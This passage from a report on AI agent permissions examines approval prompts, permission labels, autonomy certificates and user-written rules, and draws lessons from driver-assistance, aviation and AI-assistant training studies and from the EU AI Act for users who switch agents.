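Yao and colleagues calculated the effect of a common rule requiring every application to ask for approval unless a label marks the tool as read-only or non-destructive. They paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of 25 applications and found no enforced approval in 60.7% of pairs. The rule would cut that to 5.4%. But for tools that only looked destructive, it would also raise the share of pairs with approval prompts from 32.5% to 82.6%. These are shares of pairs rather than of real actions, so they don't measure how many prompts a person would see. Still, such a rule could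 prevent many surprises, though it would add more of the trivial prompts that led the office manager to stop reading them.

A group that includes people from GitHub, OpenAI and Microsoft is considering better labels, but the group can only make recommendations, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*.

### Certificates for whole agents

Feng and colleagues propose certifying the whole agent instead. An autonomy certificate would state the highest of their five levels at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and evidence that it stays within that level. An outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, would test the agent before issuing the certificate. The developer would have to renew it after a change such as a new tool.

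In the proposed test, the agent first works alone on a set of tasks. If it fails too often, a person gives it more help in each round until it succeeds. An agent that needs no help is at level 5, and one that needs only approvals is at level 4.

This test would probably put both agents A and B at level 4, because its five levels are too coarse to separate them. If the test tasks included nothing that agent B treats as risky, agent B would finish them alone and count as level 5.

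A certificate also gives only a maximum level. A product with six permission modes would presumably get the level of its most permissive mode, whichever one the user had chosen. Feng and colleagues intend the certificates mainly for developers, auditors and other agents. The certificates may be more useful to a company deciding which agents to allow than to a user who wants to know whether an agent will ask before deleting a file.

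### Rules that follow the user

Users could also carry their own rules from one agent to the next. *PegasusAI Studio* does something similar within one platform by giving all its coding agents the same approval policy. By default, they can edit files in the user's project folders freely but must ask before writing anywhere else in the home folder. They must also ask before submitting a computing job, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands. This goes further than Happier, whose shared mode names mean different things for different agents.

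A shared policy is easier to enforce when one organisation runs the platform. A search found no policy format that several vendors' agents accept. Only six of the 21 research proposals surveyed in *How Agents Ask for Permission* clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. But people's preferences may be stable enough to write down. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that individuals were highly consistent about data access within a particular context.

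Yan's experiment with 113 people tested whether such rules protect users. People in one group set their own rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and accessing private information. Because these categories describe what happens to the user rather than the agent's tools, they could apply to any agent. They also avoid Grudin's complaint about interfaces that mirror the software.

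| | Approved each action | Automatic review | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action (margin of error roughly 8 to 32) and 14.5 points less than the automatic review group. The 14.5-point difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for making several comparisons.

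The main reason is that people usually chose "ask" as their rule and then approved most of the overreaching requests that came back to them. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. The firm rules worked better. "Never" blocked 31 overreaching actions, while "allow" let 15 through.

If this group had approved requests at the same rate as the people who saw every action, it would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than those people did. The gap therefore came from how people answered the prompts.

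It is unclear why they approved so readily. Writing rules may have made them feel they had already taken precautions. People who chose "never" also saw no prompts of that kind, so those who did see them may have been more willing to approve. That can't explain the whole gap, because the share of actions blocked includes those that "never" stopped. Yan also assigned the last recruits only to this group, but the gap was larger, at 25 points, among those who joined earlier.

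"Ask" was still a reasonable choice. People had to write their rules before they knew what the agent would request, and "never delete anything" would also have blocked useful deletions. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as one for a particular recipient.

The experiment used only one simulated agent, so it didn't test whether rules help people who switch. A shared rule to ask before deleting would have made agent B ask the office manager about the drafts, and she would then have had to read the question. In Yan's study, 29 people had rules that triggered a request to delete an old work timesheet, and 17 of them approved it.

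Shared rules also need software that can recognise what each tool does. In a simulation, Yan's classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked, although the test deliberately included ambiguous tools. The classifier ran in a program between the agent and its external tools, so it would miss anything the agent did with its built-in tools.

### A permission label for agents A and B

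The following label is an invented, untested example. Every agent's label would have the same rows and use the same three phrases: "asks you first", "may act without asking" and "can't do this". The last column marks what changes when the office manager switches from agent A to agent B.

| Illustration: work in the client folder | Agent A | Agent B | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | May act without asking | May act without asking | |
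| Edit or rename a file | Asks you first | May act without asking | **Changed** |
| Delete a file | Asks you first | May act without asking | **Changed** |
| Overwrite the shared archive | Asks you first | May act without asking | **Changed** |
| Send an email | Can't do this | Can't do this | |
| Questions in a job with 200 file changes | About 200 | About 5 | **Changed** |

"Asks you first" should mean that the agent always asks. The archive row doesn't have this label, even though agent B asked before overwriting the archive. Agent B asked only because it judged that action to be risky, and it might judge the next one differently. If agent B's developer added a fixed rule about the archive, the label could change.

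The deletion row addresses the office manager's false belief about the drafts. The last row addresses her habit of clicking too fast by showing that agent B's questions are rare and deserve more attention than agent A's. Knowing this may not be enough to stop her, so agent B's prompts should also look different from agent A's.

The label would have to come from the settings the software enforces and change whenever the mode does. Otherwise it could mislead people, as the Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting did. The software would also need information about which tools can delete files. Until it has that information, it should treat any tool without a trustworthy label as able to delete them.

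## Onboarding and disclosure as remedies

A permission label for agent B helps only if the office manager reads and acts on it. The label is a form of disclosure, which means telling users, before or during use, what a system may do and when it will ask for approval. Onboarding is the instruction or practice people get when they start using a system.

Onboarding and disclosure can each fail at several points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of people who switch to agent B notice a statement that it deletes files without asking. Of those, 60% understand it, 70% of those who understand it remember it a month later, and 75% of those who remember it check their files before starting a job. A quiz right after the notice would show that 48% had learned the rule, but a month later only about 25% would be acting on it.

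The closest evidence on onboarding and disclosure comes from driver assistance. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a car at a set speed and slows it for the car in front, but it fails to detect some obstacles. Like an agent, it does part of the job and leaves the rest to a person, who may be wrong about which part it handles.

### What owners know about their own cars

Many people don't know which driver assistance features their car has. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,487 people in the US who owned or leased a car from model year 2021 or later. According to a Consumer Reports catalogue, every car in the survey came standard with adaptive cruise control (ACC) and lane keeping assistance, which helps with steering. Yet 17.1% of respondents said their car had no ACC, and 29.4% said it had no lane keeping assistance.

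Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. People made more errors about lane keeping than about adaptive cruise control, but slightly more of them were very or fully confident about it (77.5%, compared with 73.4%). The predicted share of owners who were right about lane keeping rose from about 61% for 2021 models to over 90% for 2025 models.

Every car in the survey had both features, so anyone who guessed "yes" counted as correct, and the survey could only detect people who didn't know about a feature their car had. With agents, the dangerous error is believing in a feature that doesn't exist, as when the office manager believes agent B has a safeguard it lacks.

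Mohammad and colleagues suggest a guided first use, partly because people who were confident and right often gave "I used it" as their reason. But someone who thinks her car has no lane keeping is unlikely to say she has used it, so the same pattern would appear even if first use taught people nothing.

### Knowing a limit and driving accordingly

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, has sponsored several studies of whether better knowledge leads to safer driving. One of them, *The Impact of Driver’s Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* (2020), reports on 78 drivers in a simulator. All of them learned how to switch on and adjust adaptive cruise control, but only half received details about its limits. That half scored 93% on a test of their understanding, and the other half scored 66%.

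The drivers then met three hazards that ACC did not respond to: a slow motorcycle, roadworks and a car near the edge of its lane. The better-informed drivers were more likely to switch ACC off for the motorcycle, but not for the other two hazards. Among those who switched it off, the better-informed drivers did so sooner and kept a greater distance from the hazard.

The researchers used a screening questionnaire to assign drivers to groups, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of instruction. The better-informed drivers may have understood ACC better, or cared more about it, before receiving any instruction.

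Beggiato and Krems (2013) came closer to isolating the effect of information. As *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* describes, they divided 51 drivers into three matched groups and gave each group a different description of the same adaptive cruise control (ACC) system. One was correct, one omitted the system's problems, and one added problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks.

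During each drive, people also worked on a visual task in the car, which they should have done less if they expected trouble. Correctly informed drivers did work on it less in situations that ACC might not handle. Drivers who hadn't heard about the problems did so only after running into them. Telling people about a limit therefore changed how they used their attention as well as what they believed.

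By the second drive, people in the third group were already less watchful for the problems they had been falsely warned about. Forgetting those warnings did no harm, but people could forget a warning about a real but rare problem in the same way. In a later study on real roads, 15 drivers read the owner's manual and then drove one route ten times over two months. They too tended to forget limits they hadn't encountered.

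The office manager may therefore be more likely to remember agent B's rule if she sees the agent apply it. Agent B deletes drafts without asking during ordinary work, so a list of deleted files after each job would keep reminding her. If it deletes them silently, she may have forgotten the sign-up notice by the time a deletion matters.

### What experience and training left unchanged

Experience alone seems to raise confidence faster than knowledge. Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences*, followed 39 people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control and tested them six times over six months. Among the 37 who finished, the average knowledge score rose from 68.6% to 74.9%, an increase that could be due to chance, while confidence rose from 70.6% to 84.1%.

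Twelve of these owners ended up confident but poorly informed. Their scores fell by an average of 3.6 points while their confidence rose by 18.5. The researchers grouped people by final score, so some decline in the low-scoring groups was likely, but the rise in confidence is still worrying. An office manager who has used agent B for six months without an accident may feel she understands it for much the same reason.

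Twenty-seven of the owners then drove in the simulator and met the same three hazards as the drivers in the earlier study. Their scores didn't predict how quickly they responded, but when Carney and colleagues added the 78 earlier drivers to the analysis, higher scores went with faster responses. They attribute the lack of a relationship among the 27 owners to the small sample. That is plausible, but the combined analysis is also subject to the uncertainty about how the earlier groups were formed.

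They also say they didn't examine how well understanding of one ACC system transfers to another. That question matters most for people who switch agents, and none of these driving studies answers it.

In a small randomised experiment, training improved drivers' knowledge of adaptive cruise control (ACC) but did not clearly improve their performance. Pradhan, Hungund and colleagues, in *How Does Training Influence Use and Understanding of Advanced Vehicle Technologies*, divided 24 drivers who knew little or nothing about ACC into three groups. One read extracts from owner's manuals, another studied a diagram of how the system moves between states, and a control group read about unrelated features. Knowledge rose reliably in the two trained groups but not in the control group.

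The drivers then answered questions in a simulator, such as whether ACC was active, and followed instructions to change its settings.

| | Manual | Diagram | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers while driving | 85% | 77% | 71% |
| Instructions carried out correctly | 72.5% | 77.5% | 75% |
| Average time to respond | 3.83 seconds | 4.00 seconds | 4.18 seconds |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although the paper's abstract says trained drivers were more aware of the system's state. With about eight people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. Some questions were also too easy to test training, since anyone can read a speedometer. The experiment therefore does not show whether training changed what people did.

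General instruction may also leave out important details. *Consumer Driving Automation System Education* compared an owner's manual with multimedia lessons and found that people remained less sure of specifics, such as how to activate a feature and what its alerts meant. People who had the multimedia lessons felt more familiar with the technology, but that doesn't mean they knew when it would stop helping.

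### Accurate information that misleads

Two accurate descriptions of a system can leave people with different beliefs about it. Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, taught 90 drivers to use a Cadillac that could control its own speed and steering on a motorway. Half received materials that called the system "AutonoDrive" and stressed what it could do, while the other half received materials that called it "DriveAssist" and stressed its limits. Both sets of materials contained the same basic safety information.

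Nearly everyone understood that they had to pay constant attention. But according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's summary of the study, the AutonoDrive group was more likely to believe, wrongly, that the car would respond to a construction worker standing in the road. On a real motorway, these drivers also kept their hands off the wheel for longer. When the system unexpectedly handed back control, they were more likely to take at least five seconds to respond.

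The experiment changed the name and the emphasis together, so it can't show how much the name mattered. Still, it suggests that products with modes called "Auto" or "Ask for approval" could give users the wrong impression even if the documentation lists every exception correctly.

Singer and Jenness also compared a brochure, a video and an on-road demonstration as ways to train drivers. People found the demonstration most useful, but those who had it kept their hands and feet away from the controls most and were least likely to respond promptly when the system handed back control. Singer, Tefft and colleagues (2024), in *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System*, report that the form of training affected expectations about avoiding collisions before the drive but not after it. A demonstration may therefore affect beliefs only briefly, but the first drive is when people know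 the system least.

Practice may work better if it includes failures. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS* (2023), 16 people who were new to adaptive cruise control (ACC) drove in a simulator four times, about a week apart. One group faced only routine difficulties, such as slow traffic. The other also faced rare ones, such as a car straddling two lanes. After one session, the second group understood ACC as well as the first group did after four.

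The difference is large, but the study had very few participants and measured what they knew rather than how safely they drove. The result suggests that a practice job for agent B should include an unpleasant surprise. For example, the agent could delete a dummy draft without asking, then request permission for something the user ought to refuse.

### How aviation trains pilots on differences

Aviation regulators have a formal way to decide how much training a pilot needs when moving between similar aircraft. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out five levels of training.

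| Level | Typical training | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reading a bulletin or handout | Pilots can handle the difference once they know about it |
| B | A video, class or computer course | The difference needs explaining, but not practice |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces the system | Pilots must learn to operate a system differently |
| D | Practice of particular manoeuvres on a more realistic device | The difference affects how pilots fly those manoeuvres |
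| E | A full course in a simulator or aircraft, leading to a new licence rating | The aircraft are too different for shorter training |

The manufacturer proposes a level, and an FAA board evaluates the proposal. The board may have pilots who know the old aircraft fly the new one to see how they perform. It then publishes minimum requirements for moving between the aircraft, and these can depend on the direction of the move. Each airline also compares the aircraft in its own fleet, which may have different equipment.

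Pilots who regularly fly more than one type of aircraft also have to stay in practice. The FAA sets separate requirements for recent experience, and US airline pilots generally need three take-offs and landings in a type within the previous 90 days. European guidance limits which combinations of aircraft a pilot may fly. It also says pilots should normally keep to aircraft under one licence endorsement during a duty period, unless the airline gives them enough time to prepare for the change.

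This approach fits the office manager's problem well. A bulletin, which would be level A, might be enough to tell her that agent B deletes drafts without asking. Changing her habit of approving prompts is closer to level C, because she has to practise a new response to a familiar event. The direction of the switch matters too, since moving from agent B back to agent A mostly just slows her down.

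The system works only if the regulator knows what has changed. After Boeing misled the FAA about MCAS, the FAA accepted level B training for pilots moving to the 737 MAX. It required simulator training only in 2020, when it cleared the aircraft to fly again. Agents have no comparable regulator, and their developers change them far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft.

### Explaining an AI writing assistant

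Few experiments have tested whether explaining an AI system to people changes how they use it. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) ran one for *From Use to Oversight*, asking 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI writing assistant. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked, including how the language model produced suggestions and how the software filtered them. Two of every five suggestions contained a deliberate spelling or grammar error.

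The longer video improved people's understanding, but their letters contained more errors per word, and they accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. The two groups didn't differ reliably in how often they asked for, accepted or edited suggestions.

Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made people trust the assistant too much, but other causes are hard to rule out. Native English speakers made up 66.7% of the group that saw the short video and 41.7% of the other group. The researchers found no sign that this difference explained which suggestions people accepted. But people also wrote much of the text themselves, and their own errors would count against the finished letters.

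The result may also be unstable, since a pilot with eight people found the opposite pattern. In the pilot, errors appeared in 22% of the suggestions accepted by the group with the short video and 11% of those accepted by the other group.

Everyone interviewed had noticed errors in the suggestions, yet some faulty suggestions still went unnoticed. Knowing that an assistant makes errors evidently doesn't ensure that people catch them all.

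The study's longer video explained how the assistant worked rather than which errors to look for, so the study doesn't show that disclosure is useless for agents. An explanation of how agent B's model assesses risk could be just as irrelevant to the office manager. She would learn what to check from a shorter disclosure, such as "Agent B deletes files without asking."

### What developers disclose and what EU law requires

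Developers publish much less about safety than about features. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which academic researchers released in February 2026, examined 30 prominent agents. It found that developers had disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 agents, and it found no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the most autonomy.

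These gaps matter to a company choosing an agent, but filling them might not help the office manager. A safety report may include how often agent B makes harmful changes but not whether it will ask for her approval first. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish detailed permission guides, so missing documentation can't explain all of users' false beliefs.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to give clear instructions to the organisations that use them (deployers). The instructions must cover the system's purpose, capabilities and limits, the circumstances in which it could cause harm, and the arrangements for human oversight.

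Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it runs. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

The high-risk category includes certain uses of AI in areas such as hiring, education, credit and critical infrastructure. It also includes some AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. An agent that tidies client folders usually wouldn't be high-risk, but it could be if a company used it to screen job applicants.

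The Act originally set these requirements to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Even then, neither article will require a provider to test whether people arriving from another system understand what has changed. A provider could satisfy Article 13 with instructions that describe agent B accurately but don't mention that agent A's users are likely to expect agent B to ask before each deletion.

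### Four ways to tell the user

A developer could tell the office manager about agent B's limits at sign-up, let her discover them in a harmless practice job, display the current mode at all times, or remind her whenever the agent's authority changes. Nobody appears to have compared these methods among people who switch agents, so the evidence in the table comes from other settings.

| Method | Closest evidence | Error it could prevent | Main weakness |
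|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at sign-up | Drivers who knew ACC's limits in advance prepared for them | Waiting for a question that agent B won't ask | Users forget limits they don't meet, and the notice becomes outdated |
| Practice with a harmless task | Drivers who met rare difficulties in a simulator learned faster | The same false belief, and perhaps hasty approval | Practice in which everything goes well may make users overconfident |
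| Persistent mode indicator | Studies of car displays have had mixed results | Acting as if an earlier mode were still on | Users may stop looking at it |
| Reminder when authority changes | Researchers have recommended reminders about ACC's limits, but the studies above didn't test them | Relying on an old default after an update | Users may dismiss it like any other notification |

The notice has the strongest evidence of changing behaviour, but that evidence comes from drivers who encountered the limits soon after reading about them. People who sign up for an agent may not give it an important task for weeks. They may also skip the notice, which participants in an experiment have little opportunity to do.

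Unlike a notice, practice shows whether the user has understood. If the office manager waits for the agent to ask first during the practice job and a dummy file disappears, she learns that she was wrong without losing a real file. But practice takes time, and a user who has just installed an agent usually wants to get on with her work. A two-minute exercise would be easier to justify for an agent that can delete or send things than for one that can only draft.

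A persistent indicator helps people who know to check it. The pilots of Asiana Flight 214 had "HOLD" on their main displays and didn't notice it, so being visible isn't enough. An indicator that says "Auto" also requires the user to remember what "Auto" covers. A label like "Can delete files without asking" takes up more space, but the user doesn't have to remember what it means.

A reminder would be most useful just before the first job under new rules. Anthropic gave one-time notices when it changed Claude Code's default, but no published figures show how many users understood them. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Consumer Education and Training for Vehicle Automation* (2024), a workshop of 21 specialists listed just-in-time training and software updates sent to cars among the topics that still needed research. The experiments by Vance and colleagues also suggest that users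 will dismiss reminders that resemble the notifications they dismiss all day.

The methods work better together than their separate weaknesses suggest. A reminder can cover a default that changes next month, which a notice can't, but neither gives the office manager practice at refusing a request.

### Why correct knowledge can leave slips

All four methods mainly address misunderstandings. The office manager could answer every question about agent B correctly and still click "allow" before reading the archive prompt. The workshop's specialists called for more research on a similar distinction, between knowing how a system works and using that knowledge in the moment.

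The driving studies are consistent with this but don't prove it. Nearly all of Singer and Jenness's drivers knew they had to pay attention, yet some took at least five seconds to respond. They may have been slow because they trusted the car, their attention had wandered, or the situation was new to them, none of which is quite the same as carrying out an old habit.

Practice might weaken the habit of approving prompts, but a few harmless prompts are unlikely to undo thousands of earlier approvals. A specific plan, such as "when a prompt appears, I'll read the file name first", may help more because it ties the new action to the old routine, as the more successful plan did in Labrecque and colleagues' experiment. Agent B could also require the user to type a file's name before the agent overwrites it. She wouldn't have to remember a plan, but typing could become automatic if she had to do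 it often.

Researchers could find out which remedy is needed by testing knowledge and behaviour in the same people. Suppose 20 people approve a harmful overwrite, and 14 of them correctly say that agent B asks only about actions it considers risky. A clearer notice about when agent B asks could correct the beliefs of at most the other six. Some of the 14 may have read the request and misjudged it, so the researchers would also need to record how long each person looked at the request before clicking.
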